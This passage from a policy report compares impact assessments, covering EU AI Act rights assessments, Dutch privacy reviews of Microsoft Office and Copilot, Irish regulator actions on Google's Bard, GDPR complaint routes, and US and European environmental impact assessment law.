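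Tolerating a risk to someone's right is not the same as violating it. Every hospital that keeps records accepts some chance that an employee will read a neighbour's file, and patients would be worse off without records. If the employee does read the file, however, the hospital owes the patient a remedy for that wrong, even if the chance was small and the precautions were good. People managing risks tend to overlook the wrong and the remedy owed for it. The Code has signatories decide whether the remaining risks are "acceptable" and requires them to report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them plan what they would owe the victims, so Linis-Dinco's complaint is justified on this point.

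The UN Guiding Principles avoid the problem because they use severity only to decide which harms to address first. The least severe harms must still be addressed, and their victims keep their claim to a remedy.

The protesters against the third draft asked the drafters to put fundamental rights on the list of compulsory risks, because only listed risks came with a level the company would not accept and a procedure for withholding the model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) go further in the same direction in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their first version, from November 2024, dealt with dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. After workshops with outside experts, they extended it to discrimination, abusive images and economic disruption, arguing that the worst damage may build up gradually as AI spreads through hiring, lending and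 public services. They offer a template for setting thresholds and leave the exact limits to others. For someone whose rights a chatbot may harm, leaving those rights out of the risk assessment is usually a bigger problem than a badly designed risk score.

### One rating for each right

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note written for the Commission's research department, shows how an assessor can measure risks to rights without offsetting one against another. It advises scientists seeking EU funding for projects that use AI. The note is not official EU guidance, but its method is meant to fit the AI Act. The assessor rates the danger to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, combining likelihood with the UN's three measures of severity. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports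 that the method produces no numerical score and no average across rights.

For example, suppose a city council has two AI tools. Tool A takes applications for emergency housing by telephone, but it often rejects callers with speech impairments, who may then sleep on the street. Tool B sorts residents' letters and is somewhat unreliable in every respect. The council turns the four levels into numbers from 1 to 4.

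| Right | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Data protection | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Free expression | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Rights of the child | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Non-discrimination | Very high (4) | Medium (2) |
| Average | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If the council used the averages, it would repair the letter sorter first and might well leave the telephone tool alone, whereas the separate ratings would lead it to take the telephone tool out of service immediately.

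Even when each right is rated separately, harm to a small group can be underrated. If only 100 of 10,000 callers have a speech impairment, an assessor who counts how many people the harm could reach may lower the discrimination rating to medium. This is less likely under the UN's ranking, because gravity alone can make a harm severe. An assessor using the four levels should get the same result by rating the danger to callers with speech impairments rather than to all callers.

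Mantelero also warns against relying on data protection assessments, which in practice pay little attention to other rights. The 2026 amendments slightly encourage such reliance. They let an organisation copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into the FRIA, and they require the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, to provide a questionnaire. This will save work, but it may also tempt a busy welfare office to paste in what it has and complete the rest without much thought.

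### What Dutch trials found

Dutch public bodies began testing such assessments before the EU required them, partly because a scandal over wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits had shown the harm careless risk scoring can do. Skoric and colleagues interviewed 15 people who develop or assess AI in national and local institutions. Most cases had no official or clear process for assessing a system's impact. Nearly everyone knew the general principles of responsible AI, but most complained that the guidance was hard to apply or the scoring too rigid. Six said they needed a wider range of experts, and five said policymakers struggled to understand how to assess a model.

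The interviews were about how institutions assess AI and were not designed to count the systems an institution later altered or dropped. They do suggest that Article 27 will apply to many offices that have nobody ready to carry out the assessment it requires, which makes the delay to 2027 easier to defend.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected what it found and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who objected to the project. In a live trial in 2023, the model showed a new bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, and the city abandoned it. This is step 4 on the outcome scale, though the measurements probably contributed more to the decision than the consultation did, since the city had gone ahead with the trial despite the objections.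 A written assessment without a trial would have missed the new bias.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted another hybrid method, HUDERIA, in 2024. Assessors first study the system's context to decide whether it needs a full assessment, then consult the people it may affect, rate the possible harms and write a plan to reduce them. The ratings combine probability with scale, scope and reversibility. Unlike Article 27, HUDERIA makes consultation a separate stage, but no company or government has to use it.

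### Complaints, explanations and alerts

The Act gives people some standing before regulators, most of it after a system is in use. Under Article 86, when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right against a private employer that never had to carry out a FRIA. The right will probably be of little use before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until then.

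Article 85 is broader, because it lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the responsible authority, even if they are not a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account but need not decide the individual case. For chatbots whose maker also built the model, such as ChatGPT, that authority is generally the AI Office, which has had sole charge of them since July 2026. It can act on a complaint by demanding documents, inspecting a company's offices, ordering changes and imposing fines. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act on a case referred by a national authority, but the Act sets no such deadline for answering a member of the public.

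Equality bodies and other public defenders of rights may obtain documents created under the Act through the market surveillance authority. A charity for people with speech impairments could not use this provision to demand the council's FRIA for its telephone tool, but it could ask an equality body to do so. Police and migration authorities are harder to scrutinise. Access Now criticises the Act for exempting them from transparency requirements, although a wrong decision by either can deprive a person of their liberty.

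A company that has built a product on a model can lodge a complaint about the model with the AI Office, and national authorities can ask the office to step in. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is a model with systemic risk that the Commission has not yet classified as one. The parents of a teenager who confides in a chatbot have none of these rights. They can complain to the AI Office about the chatbot, but if they believe that its maker wrongly left emotional dependence off the list of systemic risks, they can only write to the office or the panel and hope that one of them takes it up.

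## Microsoft and the Dutch government's data protection assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act will not require anyone to assess fundamental rights until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the requirement will work. But since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) like the one Snap had to rewrite. Dutch public bodies have used them to get Microsoft to change software that it sells worldwide.

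### What the GDPR requires

Article 35 applies when an organisation plans to use personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly if the technology is new. It gives three examples: automated profiling that leads to serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of other cases and can list exemptions. The Dutch regulator has drafted exemptions to relieve small businesses, as Dutch IT Channel's *AP versoepelt DPIA-plicht voor ondernemers* reports.

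The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, has to carry out the assessment. A processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions, only has to help. A ministry that gives its staff Microsoft Word may therefore have to assess software that Microsoft wrote and understands far better than the ministry does.

A DPIA must contain at least four things:

1. A description of the planned use of data and its purposes.
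2. A judgement on whether that use is necessary and proportionate.
3. An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms.
4. The measures planned against those risks.

The controller must ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views "where appropriate", which gives it wide discretion not to ask. If its planned measures would still leave a high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the plan. The controller has no general duty to publish its DPIA. If it considers the remaining risk acceptable, it has to send the DPIA to the regulator only on request. A company that fails to carry out a required DPIA can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

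A DPIA is partly rights-based and partly risk-based. It assesses risks to people's rights, which can include free expression and equal treatment as well as privacy. It also depends on thresholds, with one level of risk triggering the assessment and another triggering the consultation. Because it covers only the use of personal data, it is little help in assessing risks from pathogens or from a child's attachment to My AI.

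### Office on 300,000 government computers

In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security hired Privacy Company, a consultancy, to assess Microsoft Office. The ministry's purchasing office, SLM Rijk, negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations, including those of the police, the courts and the tax authority.

The problem was what the assessors called diagnostic data, which Microsoft stores about how people use its software. According to Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*, Office sent 23,000 to 25,000 types of events to Microsoft's servers, about 20 times as many as Windows 10 did on its fullest setting. One such event was pressing the backspace key several times in a row, which may mean that the writer can't spell a word. When someone looked up a word in the online spelling checker or translator, Microsoft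 also collected the sentence before and after it. A detective who translated one word of a witness statement could have unknowingly sent part of the statement to the United States.

Users could not see this data or switch off its collection, and Microsoft's engineers could add new types of events at any time. The assessors identified eight high risks. They disputed Microsoft's claim to be only a processor, because Microsoft decided what to use the data for and how long to keep it. They advised government bodies to block the optional online services, avoid Microsoft's cloud storage and consider trying other software, though they admitted that some of this advice would not always be realistic.

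Microsoft offered new settings before the report came out and made larger changes over the following year, but not all customers received the same changes.

| Change | Who got it |
|---|---|
| Public documentation of the data and a tool for viewing it | Users of Office 365 ProPlus, the installed business version, worldwide |
| Settings to reduce collection and switch off 14 online services | Administrators of the same version worldwide |
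| A contract with three permitted purposes instead of eight, no profiling or advertising, and a right to audit | Dutch central government, from May 2019 |
| New standard privacy terms based on the Dutch contract | Commercial cloud customers worldwide, announced in November 2019 |

The new terms covered only commercial customers, so they excluded people who had bought Office for home use. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) explained that the Dutch government's contract left out Windows and the mobile apps, and that at least three of the iPhone apps sent usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. SLM Rijk told government bodies to avoid the mobile and browser versions for the time being. A year later, Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) still found six high risks in those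 versions, and Microsoft promised to reduce them.

These changes are mostly step 2 on the outcome scale, because Word and Excel worked as before for the same people. The scale does not cover contracts, but the contract may have mattered more than the settings because it limited what Microsoft could do with data it had already collected.

The evidence that the assessment caused the changes is unusually good. Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019) names the Dutch ministry as the customer with which Microsoft developed the new terms, and companies rarely give outsiders that much credit. But Microsoft was also under pressure from the EU's own data protection supervisor, which was investigating its contracts with EU institutions at the time, and Microsoft (2019) attributed its new privacy tools to discussions with the Dutch ministry "and other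 customers".

### Copilot in ministries and universities

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and answers questions using an organisation's own files. SLM Rijk and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, completed a DPIA of Copilot in December 2024. Most Dutch public bodies had not yet adopted it, but Microsoft had been selling it to large businesses for over a year.

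The assessors identified four high risks and seven lesser ones. SLM Rijk told government bodies in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) that most of the high risks came from Microsoft's secrecy about its use of personal data. Someone who asked for a copy of their data might get an incomplete answer, and a customer could not tell what data Microsoft collected to run the service or why.

Some risks came from the customers themselves. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for Dutch municipalities from their information security service, warned that Copilot can draw on documents that an organisation has forgotten to restrict. A badly protected file about an employee's illness might go unnoticed for years until Copilot turned it up in reply to a colleague's routine question.

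SURF and SLM Rijk gave different advice about the same four risks. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reported that SURF told institutions not to let staff and students use Copilot. Computable noted that SURF would withdraw this advice if Microsoft reduced the high risks. SLM Rijk said that government bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully but need not stop small, well-supervised pilots.

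At that point Microsoft had made no concrete promises. It later sent SLM Rijk a letter with commitments due by 4 April 2025. Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* reproduces the letter. Microsoft promised to keep diagnostic data for no more than 18 months, except for security or legal reasons, and to describe in more detail the data it collected. On accuracy, it promised little more than to discuss standards and look into options.

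According to the letter, Microsoft expected SLM Rijk in return to amend the DPIA to show that its concerns "have been addressed". A buyer that negotiates over the wording of its own assessment gains influence over the product but risks losing some of its independence, because both sides want the talks to end in a purchase.

A second assessment for SURF, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), lowered all four risk ratings in September, but only two of them to low. This suggests that Microsoft got only part of what it wanted.

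| Problem | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot gives wrong or incomplete information about people | High | Medium |
| Microsoft keeps data about use for too long | High | Medium |
| People can't get all their own data | High | Low |
| Microsoft doesn't explain the data it says it needs | High | Low |

The second row concerns the 18-month limit, which Microsoft had offered as a solution and the assessors now considered excessive. On accuracy, PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes a test in which Copilot listed five recent scientific papers with different titles and gave the same source for all of them. Microsoft promised interface changes that would encourage users to check answers, but kept the details confidential.

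Microsoft had also added a filter to stop Copilot from judging employees based on their work messages. Without it, a manager could use Copilot to identify which team member seems least committed. But Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not adjust the filter. They also had no good way to tell whether it was removing harmless information from answers.

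SURF now advised institutions to be cautious with Copilot instead of refusing it. Several of the low ratings depended on institutions taking their own precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing and checking the quality of its work, so part of the improvement came from extra work by customers. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), written for Microsoft, reports that a further review in May 2026 left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged. Microsoft maintains that Copilot complies with the GDPR on both points. It also promotes Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA, although the assessment began as a warning to customers.

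This was again step 2 for Microsoft but step 4 for universities that followed SURF's advice, because they put off using Copilot for about nine months while people elsewhere could buy it as usual. A customer can delay its own use of a product much more easily than it can get the maker to delay a release.

### A rights assessment that SLM Rijk abandoned

SLM Rijk also began a broader assessment of Copilot, covering fundamental rights other than privacy. The AI Act did not require the assessment, but SLM Rijk wanted to gain experience with the method. It stopped partway through because the method was poorly suited to general-purpose AI. It then looked for additional methods and guidance from the European Commission and the Dutch regulator.

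The memo gives few details, but the difficulty probably comes from Copilot's range of uses. An assessor can work out whom a system for ranking job applicants might harm, but Copilot may help write both a job advertisement and a disciplinary letter, and the harms differ with each use. The DPIA was easier to finish because the assessors could examine much of the data collection without knowing what every user would ask.

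This is a serious problem for anyone who wants rights assessments of frontier models, which have even more uses than Copilot. BSR's approach of going through every right might have worked better, but SLM Rijk's experience shows that goodwill and a capable team are not enough. The DPIA also left out children, because Microsoft does not offer this version of Copilot to anyone under 18.

### Why Microsoft listened

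BSR's assessors could only advise Google and Meta. SLM Rijk and SURF had more leverage as buyers, negotiating for so many users that Microsoft had a good reason to answer them. A single school could not have had this leverage. Dutch school boards say they depend on Google and Microsoft and would be unlikely to switch on their own.

The assessors also ran their own tests instead of relying on Microsoft's descriptions. Microsoft publishes a guide, *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, with information for each part of a customer's DPIA, and a customer could copy much of it. Privacy Company intercepted the data leaving its test computers. In 2019 it found little difference between the two lowest settings for data collection in Office, although Microsoft had said that the lowest would stop Office from sending data about the installed software. Microsoft then explained that it collected two other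 kinds of data at every setting.

Because the reports were published, people who had not paid for them could use the findings. A hospital in Spain, for example, could read them and put the same questions to Microsoft, so Microsoft would have gained little by satisfying only the Dutch government. According to PPC Land, SURF said all users benefited from the improvements to Copilot.

Finally, the buyers could refuse the product. That threat was credible for Copilot, an optional extra that a university could reject while keeping Word. It was much weaker for Office, which the government could not have replaced quickly. The law probably helped more for Office, since a ministry that knew of a high risk and kept using the software could have faced action from the regulator.

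The approach has worked with other suppliers. *DPIA Google G Suite Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2020) examined Google's office software for the Dutch government. The government took the remaining risks to the Dutch regulator under Article 36, and the regulator advised against using the software until Google had dealt with them. In 2021 Google agreed to new terms for Dutch schools and universities. SLM Rijk cleared Google Cloud for central government in July 2026, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* (2026). The same month, Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* described how AFAS, a Dutch software company, was changing its personnel and payroll system after SURF found 14 high risks.

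These are all sales to large organisations. Nobody negotiates like this for the millions of people who use a chatbot at home. If they dislike the terms, they can only stop using it.

### Evidence from other assessments

The Dutch cases are probably among the best examples of DPIAs, and research on ordinary ones is less encouraging. A 2002 law requires US federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of many new computer systems. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how two agencies handled the same technology, a chip that machines can read by radio. The State Department planned to put the chips in passports, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to put them in foreign visitors' entry forms.

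The State Department's assessment was cursory. The department's first design left the holder's name, date of birth and photograph unencrypted on the chip, so a stranger with the right equipment might have read them. The department added protection after receiving more than 2,000 public comments, almost all hostile. Homeland Security assessed the risks in more depth and put only a reference number on its chip, with the personal details in a separate database.

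Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Homeland Security's staff, who included a chief privacy officer whose post Congress had created and privacy specialists working within the programme. This is plausible, and companies told BSR much the same about child rights assessments. But a comparison of two agencies can't show how much each factor contributed. The projects also differed in that international passport standards limited what the State Department could leave off the chip.

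*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024) is a much broader, systematic review of research on how organisations use these assessments. Iwaya and colleagues found 45 studies but little quantitative evidence. They appraised the quality of 28 qualitative studies, which rely on material such as interviews and documents, and only three quantitative ones. Many had weaknesses in their methods, and some results contradicted each other. The studies report benefits, such as finding problems early, and drawbacks, such as the work involved.

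A review like this can show what practitioners think of the assessments but not whether the assessments prevent harm. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without a DPIA, or at least follow the same product before and after one. They would also need access to organisations that carry out DPIAs badly, which are the least likely to grant it.

### Bard, PaLM 2 and the Irish regulator

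Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually takes the lead in supervising them. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and was about to launch it in the EU that June. The DPC said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a DPIA, and Google postponed the launch.

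Bard arrived in the EU on 13 July, about a month late. The DPC said Google had given users more information and more control over their data, and had agreed to report back after three months. The delay is step 4 on the outcome scale and the changes are step 2. The DPC's intervention very probably caused both, although Google may also have had other work to finish, since it launched Bard in Brazil and added dozens of languages on the same day.

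The DPC did not have to approve Bard, and the GDPR has no general licensing system for AI products. But a regulator can demand documents and ban an unlawful use of data, so companies have good reason to cooperate before a launch. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes how the DPC reviewed OpenAI's DPIA, asked for a demonstration and obtained clearer information for users before the EU launch in July 2025. The review was modest, but it is a rare case of an outside body examining a rights-based assessment of a leading company's AI product before release. The British regulator, by contrast, opened its investigation into Snap's My AI only after the launch.

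A second Irish case could have larger consequences. On 12 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google should have carried out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, the language model behind Bard at its EU launch. The inquiry covers the model's development, not the chatbot. If the DPC decides that a DPIA was required, developers of similar models would have to assess the risks to the rights of Europeans whose data they use before training. They could then still leave data out, but could only guess what the finished model would be able to do.

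The DPC does not appear to have announced a decision in the two years since. Google had started to replace PaLM 2 with its Gemini models nine months before the inquiry began. A ruling could still guide later developers, but it can no longer affect PaLM 2's release.

### Complaints under the GDPR

The GDPR gives individuals stronger standing than any of the company policies, before both regulators and courts.

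| Article | What a person can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | Complain to a data protection regulator | The complaint must concern the person's own data |
| 78 | Take the regulator to court over a binding decision, or if it gives no news for three months | The case is against the regulator, not the company |
| 79 | Sue the organisation that used the data | The person has to show that the use broke the GDPR and infringed their rights |
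| 80 | Ask a non-profit organisation to do any of these for them | Only some countries let it act without being asked |

The first limit is less strict than it looks. The nurse whose picture someone else gave to Grok may have no right to complain about X under the Digital Services Act, but she can complain under the GDPR because a recognisable photograph is personal data. A teenager who confides in a chatbot can object to how the company handles the messages, but less easily to any loneliness the chatbot causes. None of these articles gives a person the right to see a DPIA or to demand a new one, although a missing DPIA can support a complaint.

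People whose data will be used to train a model can have standing to complain unusually early. In June 2024 the campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries about Meta's plan to train AI on its users' posts. About a week later Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), and it did not start training until May 2025. McCann FitzGerald reports that the DPC required better information for users, less use of personal data and protection for under-18s, but has not declared the training lawful. The DPC had already been discussing the plan with Meta, so the complaints were not the only cause of the delay.

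Article 80 matters because few people will sue a technology company over their own data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that national law may allow a consumer association to sue Meta without a mandate from any particular user. In countries with such a law, an association doesn't have to find a victim willing to go to court.

Most complaints take far longer to have any effect. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data (DPC, 2026), in a case related to complaints from as far back as 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). Google went to court in November to challenge the decision (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). Irish fines become payable only once a court has confirmed them, and companies had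 paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion that the DPC had imposed, less than half of one per cent (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). But Google had already made several changes to how it handles users' data, so the unpaid fine may understate what the complaints achieved.

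## Environmental assessment in the United States and Europe

Research on data protection assessments has produced few numbers. Environmental impact assessments (EIAs) are much older, and researchers have had time to compare designs, permits and finished projects. An EIA is a study of a project's environmental effects and the alternatives to the project. Either the developer or a public body completes the study before the public body approves the project. The United States created the first national system with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970.

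One cause of the law was an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, a year earlier. According to *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026), the federal government had let Union Oil use 239 feet of protective steel casing instead of the required 300. Residents and local officials had objected to the drilling, but the company got its platform permits without a public hearing. More than three million gallons of oil escaped. Under NEPA, officials would have had to study the risk of a spill and publish their findings before deciding whether to approve the platform, though they could still have approved it.

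### From a short check to a full statement

NEPA binds federal agencies. It affects a company only when the company's project needs a federal permit, federal money or federal land. How much the agency has to write depends on how much damage it expects:

- For routine actions that it has already judged harmless as a type, such as minor repairs to a building, the agency claims a categorical exclusion and writes little or nothing.
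- If the effects might be significant, it prepares an environmental assessment. This ends either in a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or in a decision to do the full study.
- For a major action that will significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement.

Agencies handle the great majority of actions through categorical exclusions. When they do carry out a substantive review, 98% of the time it ends with an assessment rather than a full statement, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Bringing NEPA Back to Basics* (2023). Assessments are supposed to be short, but many run to hundreds of pages, and to thousands with their appendices.

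A hearing memo by the House Committee on Natural Resources (2024) sets out the usual steps of a full statement at that time:

1. The agency announces the project and asks the public what it should study.
2. It publishes a draft and gives people at least 45 days to comment.
3. It publishes a final statement and waits 30 days.
4. It issues a record of its decision.

The statement has to compare the project with alternatives. For a new road, these might include taking a longer route around a wetland, widening the old road, and building nothing. The agency describes the effects of each, so that readers can see the trade-offs of sparing the wetland. Since 2023 the law has limited most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and given agencies two years to finish them.

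### A procedure without a required result

The leading case on what NEPA requires is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in a valley in Washington State, and a local group feared it would harm the air and a large herd of mule deer. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for preventing the damage and a worst-case study. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency must take a "hard look" at the effects and discuss possible ways of reducing them, but does not have to adopt any of them, because NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd.

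Congress could have required agencies to reduce environmental harm as well as study it. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* points out that California's assessment law requires public bodies to adopt feasible measures or alternatives that reduce the harm. The federal rule has one practical advantage. When an agency approves a ski resort, for example, judges only have to check whether it studied the effect on deer, without deciding whether the resort justifies the harm to them.

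### Looser federal rules since 2025

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made judicial review of environmental impact statements more lenient. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate because it did not fully examine the extra drilling the line would encourage or the pollution from distant refineries. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the regulator did not have to consider other projects separate from the railway in time and place. The majority used the word "deference" to summarize how judges should treat agencies in such cases, as quoted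 in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025).

By the time of that ruling, the government was withdrawing its common regulations for agencies' NEPA reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued them for decades, but in 2024 an appeals court held that it had no authority to bind other agencies. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that President Trump then ordered the Council to rescind them. It did so provisionally in February 2025 and made the rescission final on 8 January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures, so the public's chance to comment can vary by agency.

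On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes what happens when someone challenges an environmental review in court. *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (Joule Post, 2026) describes the main changes.

| | Earlier law | The 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | People whom the decision harms | The same people, if they commented during the public comment period |
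| What a court can do about a faulty review | Cancel the approval, or sometimes order work to stop | Send the review back for correction |

Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that oil and gas companies, renewable energy developers and labour unions all supported the Act, while most Democrats in both chambers voted against it. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, objected that it "eliminates judicial review". That overstates the change, because people can still sue and win, although they can now win much less.

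### The European version

The European Union adopted its own directive in 1985, covering both public and private projects. Some types of project, such as motorways and large power stations, always need an assessment, while national authorities decide case by case about others, such as smaller livestock farms. A developer may not start work until the authority has considered the assessment and given its consent. In Denmark, this consent is normally the decision that ends the assessment procedure, according to EUFJE, a forum of European environmental judges. Like NEPA, the directive lets an authority approve a damaging project once it has considered the findings.

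### Three kinds of change

Whether a researcher notices a change to a project depends largely on when the change happens. The wind farm in this table is invented.

| Kind of change | Example | What a researcher can see |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The developer moves six turbines off a bird migration route before applying | Whatever the developer recorded or remembers |
| Imposed at approval | The authority makes the turbines stop during the migration season | A condition in the permit |
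| Abandoned | The developer gives up, or the authority refuses | The end of the project, but often not the reason |

Early changes are common because they are cheap. A designer can move a turbine on a drawing in perhaps a day, but moving one after the builders have poured the foundations would be very expensive. The developer also knows that officials and neighbours will read the assessment, and would rather remove an obvious problem than defend it in public.

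Design changes that developers make before applying for a permit are hard to measure because the application shows only the improved design. A researcher who compares the application with the permit may conclude that the most careful developer changed nothing. Asking the developer helps, but people forget old drafts and like to describe themselves as responsible. Even a well-documented change may have a cause other than the assessment, such as a nature protection law or a landowner who refused to sell.

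The best numbers on early and imposed changes come from Denmark. *EIA as Regulation* (Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen, 2005) separates changes made before the formal application, changes made during the assessment, and conditions that the authorities demanded. Developers had modified about half of the projects before applying. During the formal process, more than 90% changed, but most of those changes were minor.

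Their evaluation for the Danish environment ministry included in-depth studies of 36 cases: 12 industrial projects, 11 infrastructure projects and 13 livestock farms. The researchers read the files and interviewed officials, consultants and applicants. They had no comparison group of similar projects without an assessment, so the figure of one half, which measures how often designs changed, is only a rough guide to how often the assessment caused the change.

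In *Mission Impossible*, Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen used the same 36 cases to find out who raised the issues. They counted 725 times that someone raised a topic for discussion, and more than 80% came from the two public hearings held on each project. The hearings repeated some of officials' existing concerns but also produced new knowledge. This is useful evidence for consultation because it comes from case files rather than participants' opinions of its value.

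Many of the topics disappeared later, when officials judged which effects of an industrial project were significant. Residents talked about landscape and wildlife, and the written statements usually described both, but officials tended to return to smoke, smells and waste. Kørnøv and colleagues suggest that officials lacked methods for measuring the other effects and were unsure whether they could regulate them. The assessments never covered cumulative effects, the combined damage from several projects. OpenAI's rule that a danger must be measurable before it can have a threshold creates a similar pressure to leave out what is hard to measure, though OpenAI applies the rule openly and at the start.

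### Changing a project to avoid the paperwork

American agencies have an unusual incentive to change projects early. If an agency can reduce a project's harm enough to justify a finding of no significant impact, it doesn't have to write a full statement, which is slow and expensive to prepare and which opponents may challenge in court. A highway department might therefore add a wildlife tunnel even if its staff care little about wildlife.

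Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, calls the full environmental impact statement a "penalty default", meaning a burdensome rule that applies unless people do something better. On this view, NEPA protects the environment partly because agencies modify projects to avoid writing a full statement. The article analyses incentives and does not count modified projects, but the Danish research supports this view. Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005), in *EIA screening in Denmark*, concluded that screening, the decision on whether a project needs a full assessment, is itself a form of regulation.

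A serious weakness of the arrangement is that an agency benefits from the promise whether or not anyone keeps it. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) notes that agencies do not always carry out their plans for reducing harm and may not check whether the plans worked. NEPA itself does not require them to monitor a project afterwards. Rawlins (2007), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, argues that the practice has weakened the law and the protection it offers, since the public also loses the fuller comparison of alternatives. In the highway example, the public might never learn that a different route would have made the tunnel unnecessary.

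### What happened inside agencies

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) drew on interviews and project histories from the first decade of the National Environmental Policy Act. It examined the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, which had a reputation for building dams and cutting timber. To write environmental impact statements, both agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists, who then worked alongside the engineers. Taylor found that these specialists gained influence because they could warn colleagues that a weak statement would lose in court. Environmental groups outside the agency made that warning believable, and they relied on the specialists for information.

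This explains how a law that required no particular result could still change designs, and it resembles what Bamberger and Mulligan later found about privacy staff at Homeland Security. But Taylor did not draw a sample that could be used to calculate how often projects changed. He also chose two agencies that were sued often, so his findings may not apply to agencies that nobody sues.

### Forecasts and final decisions

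An assessment can improve a design only if its forecasts are reasonably good. In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane and colleagues compared 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements with what happened once the projects were finished. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third matched the outcome without qualification. Many were too vague to be proved wrong, such as a prediction that a project would have some effect on local traffic. The study is almost forty years old, and computer models of noise and air pollution have improved since then, but agencies still rarely check their forecasts against outcomes in this way.

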